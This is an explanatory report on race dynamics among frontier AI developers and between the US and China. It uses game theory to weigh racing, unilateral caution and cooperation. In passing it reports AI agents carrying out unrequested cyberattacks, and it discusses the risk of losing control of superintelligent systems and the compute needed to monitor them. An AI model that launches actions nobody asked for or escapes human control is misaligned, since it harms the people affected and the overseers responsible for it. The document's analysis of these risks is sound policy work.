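# Race dynamics among AI developers and great powers: why cooperation is hard to sustain and why simple strategies fail against two or more rivals

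## The competitors, what they compete for, and the basic games

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to build more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals, or to build it sooner. In some respects it is an ordinary technology race, and one formal treatment, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), starts from economists' models of firms racing for a patent. It differs in that the competitors share part of the danger. If a company loses control of a very capable system, or sells one that helps a customer build a biological weapon, the harm extends beyond that company. So a competitor that slows down for safety bears the full disadvantage of the delay but gets only part of the benefit.

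In this report, a developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable AI systems. The frontier is the highest level of capability any developer has reached. Racing means developing as fast as possible because rivals may get there first, accepting some loss of safety. Pacing means limiting the growth of capability to a speed that safety work can match.

Pacing AI development became a subject of wide public debate in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, called for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks that summer. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the heads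 of three rival companies agreed within a day. Whether a company that wants a slower pace is willing to slow down first depends on who is competing and for what.

### Who competes

As of December 2026, American companies build the most capable AI models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Their order changes with each release. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged in September that Anthropic was winning, mostly on commercial grounds such as two profitable quarters in a row. Elon Musk's xAI and Meta come next, and Amazon and Nvidia also build models.

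China has many more developers. Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund's side project, are among those with the strongest models, and Gul lists a dozen others. In June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan released a model trained without any Nvidia hardware, and by the end of the month it was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul says these firms compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign rivals, so treating China as a single player is a simplification.

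Estimates put Chinese AI models about three to eight months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks model capabilities, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own technical paper puts the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on its release in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, after newer American models came out.

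A fair reading of the evidence is that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by four to nine months. A well-known figure from Stanford University's AI Index, a performance gap of just 2.7%, seems to contradict this (The Next Web, *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap*, 2026). Part of the explanation may be the choice of test. In CAISI's results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% and DeepSeek 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but they scored 78% and 44% on an unpublished software test. Tests on which every good model scores near the maximum hide the difference, and a developer can tune its models for tests it has already seen. CAISI is part of the US government, which is a reason for some caution, but it fixed its list of tests in advance, and its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. The lag may be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are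 under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave nine months as the upper end in late November and pointed to American export controls.

These comparisons cover only released models. The leading companies also have stronger systems in-house, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries. Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how much larger or smaller the true gap is than these comparisons suggest.

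### Two linked races

The companies compete for customers, investors and skilled staff. Martin writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although OpenAI said in September that safety concerns would delay its sale. AI stocks fell when the calls for a slowdown came out that month. An executive who sincerely wants to slow down therefore faces pressure from shareholders not to.

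The American and Chinese governments compete for global power. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades. The most extreme worry is that one country gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Washington restricts China's access to the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Beijing wants faster development and technological self-reliance. Both governments also voice alarm about AI as they compete. China's state security minister warned in September that hostile forces could use AI against the country's political system, and named Claude and GPT as tools for finding weaknesses in software.

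The race among companies and the race among countries intensify each other. A lab that slows down first loses ground to its closest rivals, but if it is American it may also shrink the American lead, which gives companies a patriotic reason to keep going. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their advantage in computing power keeps them ahead. Governments also have an economic stake in the companies' speed. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US output next year, so a slowdown at a few firms would affect the whole economy.

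Restraint has the same layers. A single company can take the first step of Amodei's plan alone, by letting outside evaluators work inside it. The second step requires frontier companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with help from their governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third requires democratic governments to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

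### When speed and safety conflict

Safety work and faster development draw on the same computing power, people and, most obviously, time. A company that holds back a finished model for further tests risks losing market share to a less careful competitor. Bengio and colleagues think countries face a similar choice when they believe others are not taking comparable precautions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes developers cutting planned safety evaluations short to answer a rival's announcement with releases of their own.

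Computing power, or compute, is easier to quantify. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that initially devotes 50% of its chips to research on stronger models, 5% to safety research and 45% to paying customers. If the lab moves chips to safety from capability research, progress at the frontier slows, but less than proportionally. Progress in Gan's model depends on the square root of research compute, so halving the capability research share cuts the pace to about 71% of what it was. If the lab takes the chips from customers instead, every new capability still arrives on its original date, but customers get less compute.

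That second route can reduce the risk substantially. In a scenario that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, Gan finds that moving compute from customers to safety, most heavily in the early months, lowers the chance to 51%. Customers give up services worth about two months of normal use. If the assumed chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Because the starting probabilities are assumptions, the more useful findings are the size of the reduction and that it required no delay at the frontier. A real lab might still lose business, since the customers it turns away can go to a rival.

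Staff are the third shared resource. A researcher who spends a month looking for signs of deception in a model can't spend that month working on the next one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race between the United States and China would pull time and resources away from safety research.

The conflict is only partial, however. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a company in a hurry has more reason to do it, though it can also speed up progress at the frontier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability for damage and the commercial value of reliable systems can also change the outcome. Amodei goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practice at one company attracts recruits and so pushes the others to copy it. The essay relies on Amodei's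 own experience of hiring as evidence. It also admits a tension, because the method works best for the leading company, and being ahead also accelerates the field.

The effect of safety measures on the race between America and China depends on the measures. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. This seems plausible for testing and reporting rules, but it would not hold for a long halt by one side, which is why most people who want a halt want a mutual one.

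Buyers will pay for a model that works reliably, but much of the harm from AI falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, such as the victims of faked intimate images. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a standard market failure, in which companies spend too little on preventing damage they do not pay for.

### Four games for two players

Game theory reduces such situations to players, moves and payoffs. Here, two developers, A and B, can each hold back or speed up. Defection means speeding up, or cutting safety, while others hold back. In the tables below, each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and the numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

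A dominant strategy is a move that is better for a player than any alternative, whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A speeds up** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by speeding up. If B speeds up, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by speeding up. Speeding up is better for A in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy, and by the same reasoning it is B's. Both therefore speed up and get 2 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because a player that held back alone would get only 1. Yet both would prefer to hold back together and get 3 each. The chapter *Game Theory* in an online AI safety textbook uses this result to explain how a race can continue even when every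 party agrees that it carries a high risk of catastrophe.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A speeds up** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can run off after a hare. Neither move is dominant. Each player does best by matching its rival's move, so there are two equilibria, and both players prefer the one in which both hold back. The game is also called the trust dilemma, because each player's best move depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back. If we treat the payoffs as amounts rather than ranks, and let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back, then A expects 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from speeding up. The first is larger when *p* is above one half. When *p* is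 below one half, A speeds up only because it fears that B will.

| Chicken | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A speeds up** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers steer at each other to see who will swerve. If both players speed up, both get their worst outcome, worse even than being left behind. In each of the two equilibria where the players don't randomize, one speeds up and the other gives way. A player therefore gains by convincing its rival that it will never yield, but if both commit to speeding up at the same time, the result is disaster.

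| Deadlock | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A speeds up** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, speeding up is each player's dominant strategy. But in deadlock both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so neither would gain from an agreement to slow down.

Each of the other three games differs from the prisoner's dilemma by one swap in how the players rank the outcomes. Swapping the two best outcomes gives a stag hunt, swapping the two worst gives chicken, and swapping the middle two gives deadlock. A modest disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be, or how much a lead is worth, is therefore enough for people to choose different games. The similarity also makes the games easy to mislabel. Martin writes that the companies see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", because none wants to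 slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. In a true prisoner's dilemma that assurance would not be enough, since a player certain of its rival's restraint still gains by speeding up. Companies that would slow down once reassured are in a stag hunt. Which game fits AI best is a separate question that needs its own argument.

The games so far are played only once, so no player can respond to a defection. In a repeated game, a player can make its restraint depend on what the other has done. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models such a game, in which two firms choose their speed at every date. The prospect of losing future cooperation can sometimes keep players restrained when they would not be in a single round.

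### Three simple strategies

Most positions in the debate are versions of three strategies. The first is to race, developing AI as fast as possible to beat a rival who is less careful or more hostile. The second is to be cautious alone, keeping to a safe pace whatever the others do and accepting falling behind. The third is to cooperate, agreeing with rivals on a slower pace and keeping to it for as long as they do.

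A strategy fails when the player using it, or everyone, does worse than under an available alternative. In the prisoner's dilemma, caution fails a player whose rival speeds up, because that player gets 1 and could have had 2. Racing by both sides gives each player 2 instead of 3, but it fails them only if they could have made an agreement hold. In deadlock, the same racing does not fail A or B, though it may still fail people outside the game, who bear part of the risk and have no move.

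## The case for racing to win, and what it assumes

Most supporters of racing accept that fast AI development is dangerous. They think that losing to a hostile rival would be worse, and that the rival would keep going even if their own side stopped.

### The argument at full strength

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest version of the argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. The chapter is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work. Aschenbrenner argues that a state with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and could make a century of military progress in less than ten years.

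Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had at best as many troops and tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage, and that a few months might be enough during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.

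He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through.

Aschenbrenner thought the best Chinese models in 2024 were no better than those of second-tier American labs, but that China could compete once its leaders took the technology seriously. It could already make chips only two to three times worse for the money than Nvidia's equivalents, and in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal what it lacked, because American labs guarded their secrets badly.

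Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". Governments worried enough to sign one would also understand that a few months' lead could be decisive, so each would be strongly tempted to cheat and would fear that the other was already cheating. Arms control in the 1980s was more stable, he argues, because it left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a secret program to build more would not have stopped the other side from retaliating. A ban on superintelligence would offer no similar protection against cheating.

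So his plan is for the United States to build a comfortable lead and then use it. With a lead of about two years, it could "cash in" part of that time, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion or by moving much of its computing power to safety research. Once an American victory was clear, Washington would offer China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

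Amodei took a similar position in October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, two years before calling for a slower pace. The essay proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI, if only a temporary one. The coalition would secure its own supply chain, expand quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use military superiority to pressure other countries and offer a share of AI's benefits to any that backed it. Amodei hoped the coalition would grow until even its worst adversaries were better off joining than competing. At best, the result would be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the position they held at the end of the Cold War. The physicist Max Tegmark considers the strategy bad for American security, and reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people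 privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

American officials make the case more briefly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early September 2026 that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). He spoke weeks before the two countries' leaders planned to meet (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). A week later, with Amodei's call for pacing in the news, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium, saying the United States would lose its edge over China. He also rejected an international agency to regulate AI (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). In March, he had told a technology forum that the country must move "at the speed that victory demands", according to Speaker Johnson's office (2026).

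Johnson's position is less absolute than these phrases suggest. He told reporters that independent auditors and transparency from developers could be useful guardrails, and that companies should slow down if they want to. If all the leading American labs did slow down, however, the lead over China would shrink just as it would under a moratorium. Strictly speaking, Johnson objects to a government-ordered halt, but the argument about China, if correct, also counts against a voluntary one.

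### Denying the rival chips

A leader can also lengthen its lead by slowing the follower, and the easiest way to do that is to restrict the follower's access to the most advanced AI chips. In remarks that Senator Banks's office (2026) published in June, Representative Brian Mast argued that computing power sold to China for civilian use is the same computing power its military would use. Mast wants to deny China both the chips and the tools to make them.

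Aschenbrenner supports American export controls on chips but doubts that they can keep China out of the race, for reasons he gives in his footnotes. Making an Nvidia chip, including its memory and packaging, costs less than 20% of its price. Chips are 50–60% of the cost of a data center, so manufacturing them is at most about 12% of the total. A Chinese builder that paid three times as much for manufacturing would spend less than a quarter more on the whole data center, provided it did not also pay Nvidia's profit margin. Quantity is a bigger obstacle than price, and the controls probably have most of their effect by limiting it. In 2024 Aschenbrenner called it an open question how many such chips China could produce.

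Washington has applied its export controls inconsistently and has loosened them several times, for instance by allowing Nvidia's H200 chips into China under certain conditions. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's review of the 2024 forecasts, counts the looser controls among the developments that Aschenbrenner did not expect. Dubach finds the forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

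The controls also make diplomacy harder. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, he also asked for tighter controls. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who conclude that Americans for and against a slowdown share the aim of containing China. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," says one, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua. A state newspaper has its own reasons to print this, but a rival does have grounds for suspicion when an offer of joint restraint comes with new restrictions.

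### Four premises

The argument for racing needs four claims to be true:

1. Someone will build superintelligence, whatever the United States does.
2. Whoever builds it first wins, and the win lasts.
3. The United States and its allies would use the win better than China would.
4. The leader can spend part of its lead on safety near the end.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), a critique of racing, Katzke and Futerman point out that only well-resourced states with labs, data centers and chip plants could develop superintelligence. At present, the developer would be a company in the United States or perhaps China, and each government could stop its own companies. The claim that someone will inevitably build superintelligence is therefore a prediction that the two governments won't agree to stop, or that their agreement would fail. Aschenbrenner's argument about secret cheating supports that prediction,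 but how strongly depends on how soon the other side would notice.

The claim is stronger over a longer period. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but expect better algorithms to let many more groups build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement between two countries might only delay superintelligence. The value of the delay depends on what safety researchers could do with the extra time.

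Whether winning would be decisive is harder to settle. Katzke and Futerman argue that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage only if its military capability jumped suddenly and could defeat nuclear deterrence. If the capability rose gradually, other states could keep up or interfere. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that could protect nuclear forces. Others expect spies to erase any lead. Skeptics add that even the best weapon design has to go through procurement and production before an army can use it.

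That last objection weakens the Gulf War example. The coalition's technology was already in its tanks and aircraft, while whoever had a research lead of a year or two would first have to turn it into equipment. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. On the other hand, nobody knows what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

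Leads among released models have lasted only months so far, which is some evidence against a lasting win. But people have still set the direction of most research during this time. The record can't rule out a period of much faster progress in which a small lead grows too quickly for anyone to close.

The claim that democracies would make better use of the win has the widest support. Aschenbrenner cites the Chinese Communist Party's mass surveillance, its camps for Uyghurs and its crackdown in Hong Kong. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever, since robotic police and soldiers would never rebel and AI could find every dissenter. He prefers democracy because it can correct its mistakes, and nobody, including Americans, can be sure which values are right. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States would use the win better than China for as long as it stayed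 democratic, but they doubt that it would stay democratic.

The weakest part of the case for racing at the moment is the idea that the leader can use its lead to improve safety. Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of two months leaves "no margin at all for safety" and wants about two years. The present lead is four to nine months, so the six-month pause in his example would use up most of it or exceed it.

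It is also unclear who would use the national lead to slow down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are much closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals, so a lab that paused for six months would fall behind two American competitors first. All three would have to slow down together, either by agreement or on government orders. As Dubach describes it, Aschenbrenner's solution is for the government to take over the leading labs. Racing to win thus ends with a coordinated slowdown at home, which the race itself does nothing to prepare for.

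The claims are also in tension with each other. If a few months can decide everything, a leader with only that much of a lead would be reckless to give it up for safety, and if they can't, there is less reason to race. A two-year lead would resolve this, which is why Aschenbrenner insists on one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would choose to give up any of its lead for safety even then, because the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

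### The Manhattan Trap

The title of Katzke and Futerman's paper refers to proposals for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. They accept the two assumptions that would justify a race and argue that the same assumptions make it self-defeating. The first is that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. Three dangers follow from these assumptions, and a state would have to get past all of them to win.

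War is the most immediate danger. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each can retaliate. If an American project were about to remove China's ability to retaliate, China would have reason to see it as a threat to its existence and to attack first. It would have to act before the project was finished, and it might target data centers and chip plants with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a small nuclear strike, hoping to keep the war limited.

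Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might race without running this risk, and reject all of them:

- China might not have grasped what superintelligence means. In that case it isn't racing to build it, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. This is unlikely, because a project of that size would show up in energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
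- China might hold back because it expects to win. For that the race would have to be very close, and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

The possibility of theft makes the problem worse. If Chinese spies can steal the results, the American lead disappears, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Aschenbrenner anticipates part of this problem. He writes that the incentives to strike first will be "tremendous", at least initially, and the deal he would offer China is meant to reduce them. But he would make the offer once it was clear that the United States was going to win, which is also when China would have the strongest reason to attack. China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that would soon be able to break it without consequence. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help states make binding commitments, but nobody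 has shown how that would work between these two governments.

A better reply is that the attack might never come. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they list several reasons to doubt that it will. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over something that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of conflict.

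Not all of these doubts support the case for racing. A Chinese government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction won't bomb data centers to stop it, but it won't hurry to build it either. The case is stronger if ordinary nuclear deterrence holds until the very end, as it might. That is plausible, but a state that believes it is about to lose its deterrent forever would be hard to deter.

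A system able to defeat every army in the world would be the worst one to lose control of. Katzke and Futerman argue that if a system did provide such a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more likely. To stay ahead of every rival, it would have to improve extremely fast. Control methods that worked on a weaker version might fail on a much stronger one, and engineers would have little time to develop new methods.

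Advocates of racing answer that this danger exists whoever builds superintelligence, so the more careful side should build it. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how strong this argument can be. Suppose the United States is close to superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, whatever the result. Going ahead is then the safer choice for the United States, even though it puts all of humanity at risk.

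But the calculation leaves out war. If going ahead also carried, say, a 15% chance of provoking a ruinous attack, the total chance of disaster would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.85, or 23.5%, and holding back would be safer. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5% would also make holding back safer. All of these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a racer must compare the total danger of racing with the danger of restraint under the best agreement available. Advocates of racing usually compare only the danger of losing control with the danger of restraint under no agreement.

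The last danger is to the winner's own institutions. Whoever controlled a superintelligence that could defeat any foreign army could also use it at home, which would make a coup far easier. The controller might be one company, one project leader or one part of the national security establishment. Katzke and Futerman think a race would add to this risk because it would push development into secrecy, leaving the public no say in how the system worked or who controlled it.

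Aschenbrenner acknowledges the temptation and hopes that the checks and balances in the American constitution will contain it. This hope is weak, because those checks work partly because soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, and he expects robotic forces to obey perfectly. A supporter of racing could reply that power is already concentrated in China, and that some chance of keeping democracy is better than none. That is a fair argument against letting China win, but it doesn't favor racing over a slowdown by both countries.

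Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument is strongest against someone who fully accepts the racers' assumptions. It is much weaker against a government that wants a general technological lead but isn't trying to build superintelligence first. They say that wanting a general lead is the more common view in American politics, and they don't object to it.

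Mark Beall told a House committee in June 2025 that the United States should out-compete China commercially and militarily, but that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived" (Beall, 2025). Beall was open to a narrow deal with Beijing if each side could verify it.

### One race or several

American politicians use "the AI race" to cover much more than superintelligence. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes how they have used it to justify lighter regulation, new infrastructure, government purchasing and export controls. At a hearing on permits for broadband networks, Representative Brett Guthrie compared how fast the two countries build high-speed rail. Building rail lines quickly may be a good idea, but a country doesn't gain a decisive advantage over its rival by finishing first.

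The same applies to much of AI. Katzke and Futerman note that a country might gain more from spreading capable AI through its economy than from developing it first. The effects could resemble those of the Industrial Revolution, with countries adopting the technology gradually and rivals keeping rough military parity. This kind of competition has no point at which one country wins, and a country six months behind can still do well.

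China appears to be competing strongly in this way. According to a JPMorgan analysis quoted by Qi, the United States still leads in capability while China competes on "cost, openness and distribution". Moonshot AI and Z.ai have released models close to the American frontier that anyone can download for free. This makes sense for companies that are behind and want users, but a state would be unlikely to allow it if it believed that a few months' lead would decide who rules the world.

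Whether China is also racing to superintelligence is disputed. At the hearing where Beall testified, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", according to the U.S. House transcript (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches human abilities across most mental tasks. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, find little in China's public statements or behavior to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public and gain from policies that favor speed.

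The public evidence favors Rendall and colleagues, who limit their claim to what China does in public. But that evidence would not reveal a secret program, and a shortage of chips could make a country that wants to race look like one that doesn't. Aschenbrenner himself did not claim in 2024 that China was racing. He wrote about what would happen "if and when" its leaders recognized the importance of the technology, and he thought rapid progress in America would lead them to do so.

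So talk of a race could help to start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the American story takes hold. The stag hunt shows how this could happen. When American officials say that only winning matters, Chinese leaders have reason to think American restraint less likely, and if they come to think it unlikely enough, their best move is to speed up. Their doing so then seems to prove the Americans right. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher whom Qi interviewed, similarly complains that Americans assume "other countries will do to them what they would do to others".

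Racers can reply that staying quiet would not make the technology less powerful, and that Chinese leaders can see American data centers. This reply has some merit because speeches are easy to take back. In early October, less than a month after saying that nothing else would matter, Bessent criticized "alarmism" about AI but said more cooperation with China was desirable, as International Business Times reported in *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). Chinese leaders probably learn more from American investment and export rules than from either remark.

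## The case for being cautious alone, and what it costs

A developer or government can also hold back regardless of what its rivals do. A company that never builds a dangerous system can't lose control of one, so it removes its own share of the danger without waiting for an agreement. Its restraint may encourage others to hold back, and it gives safety researchers more time with existing models. A competitor with a lead can hold back for a while and still be ahead. Some people would add that it is wrong to help build something one expects to kill people, even if somebody else will build it anyway.

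Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described the main difficulty in the essay *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022). Several developers are crossing a minefield, each hoping to get ahead, and a mine that any of them sets off can kill them all. A developer that runs may step on a mine, but if it walks, a less careful rival may overtake it and step on one instead. Karnofsky calls this the AI deployment problem. He argues that, besides walking, a careful developer should chart a safe path, warn the others about the mines and help to stop anyone who is about to step on one, most of which is easier from near the front.

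### Three ways to hold back

The simplest form of restraint is to stop building more capable systems, but hardly anyone recommends that one company or country do this while the rest continue. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, mocks how often opponents of a pause argue against this unilateral version anyway. The supporter keeps explaining that the goal is a mutual pause and that a unilateral one wouldn't work, and the opponent keeps replying that China would never stop.

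Using a lead for safety work near the end of the race, as Aschenbrenner wants the United States to do, is more popular than pausing early. Companies and voters will tolerate only so much delay, so an early voluntary pause may use up their willingness to accept a later one. Researchers also probably learn more from a month with a nearly dangerous system than from a month with a weaker one. But a developer that waits has to keep its lead until then and recognize when that point has arrived.

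A developer can also stay at the frontier and hold itself to a higher standard than its rivals, with longer tests, tighter security and more safety research. These measures require ongoing resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed to monitor its most capable models at roughly 20% of that used to run the work being monitored. A lab can avoid some of the slowdown by taking chips from customers instead of from research, as in Gan's model. In Amodei's hopeful version, the "Race to the Top", rivals copy the higher standard. If they don't, the careful developer has added another fast competitor to the race.

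### The replacement objection

Suppose three labs would reach some dangerous level of capability after 24, 26 and 27 months, and the fastest is also the most careful. If that lab quits the race today, the world still reaches that level in month 26, only two months later.

When the lab stops, many of its customers, investors and researchers go to the other two labs. Those labs can then move faster, so the delay might shrink to one month.

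The world also gets the technology from a less careful developer. If the first lab had a 10% chance of losing control of its system and the second has a 15% chance, the first lab's decision to stop raises that risk by half. The careful lab now has no frontier model to study, no good practices for other labs to copy, and less influence when governments ask the industry for advice.

A lab with a lead can avoid much of this by using that time to be careful. In the same example, the careful lab can wait almost two months at the end and still arrive first, but not if it waits three.

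The objection assumes that the danger comes from whichever lab wins the race. If each lab's systems could cause a catastrophe on their own, having one fewer lab helps. With three labs and an independent 5% risk from each, the total risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With two labs, it is just under 10%. The risk from each remaining lab would have to rise from 5% to about 7.4% to cancel the benefit of the third lab's leaving. That could happen if the two labs took over the third one's business and sped up, but it wouldn't necessarily.

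The size of the lead matters too. If the second lab were two years behind, the first could delay the arrival of the dangerous level by two years just by stopping. No company has a lead that long now, and the United States is only four to nine months ahead of China.

Replacement is also slower when followers depend on the leader. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and the leader would reach a certain capability level in a year. If the leader stops and the follower keeps its normal speed, the follower reaches that level in 18 months. If the follower instead slows to half speed once it has nothing left to copy, it needs six months to catch up and another 24 to reach that level, or 30 months in all.

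Chinese developers may be partly in this position. *America First*, a Substack essay, draws on the researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what explains the strength of Chinese models. The essay acknowledges that the estimate is uncertain, but concludes that if it is about right, slowing American labs would probably also slow open models from the rest of the world. A model on sale is probably easier to copy than one kept inside the company, so a leader might slow its followers just by releasing later, even with its own research at full speed. That would protect its lead but do little about the danger from its internal systems.

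Finally, rivals might slow down in response. That is likely if the race is a stag hunt, and unlikely if it is a prisoner's dilemma played once.

### Pausing from behind

Most discussion of unilateral restraint is about the leader, but there is an argument that the competitor in second place should pause first. It has four conditions:

- The follower can't catch up at current speeds.
- The leader won't slow down enough on its own to be overtaken.
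- The follower would rather live in a world the leader controls than see everyone lose control to AI.
- Whoever finishes first controls the future, so second place is worth nothing.

Under these conditions the follower loses the race whatever it does, and racing only makes the leader hurry. If the follower pauses openly, the leader may use the extra time to work on safety. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the leader does so, and that this would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. The follower's pause then cuts the risk by three points on average, and the follower gives up nothing it could have won. The leader can safely respond this way if it would notice the follower starting again, if the follower still couldn't catch up, and if no new technique is likely to change who is ahead during the pause.

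The logic is sound, but the conditions rarely all hold at once. The order of the leading American labs changes with each release, so none of them has reason to think it can't win. Second place is worth a great deal of money, and a country with slightly weaker AI may still be able to defend itself. A brief pause may also be far too short to make a superintelligence safe, and progress near the end may be too abrupt for anyone to respond to a pause in time. The argument fits best in a desperate situation with one clear leader, but there the follower may well distrust the leader too much to accept the third condition.

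OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter's example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified, so it could easily avoid keeping the promise.

### Can the United States afford it?

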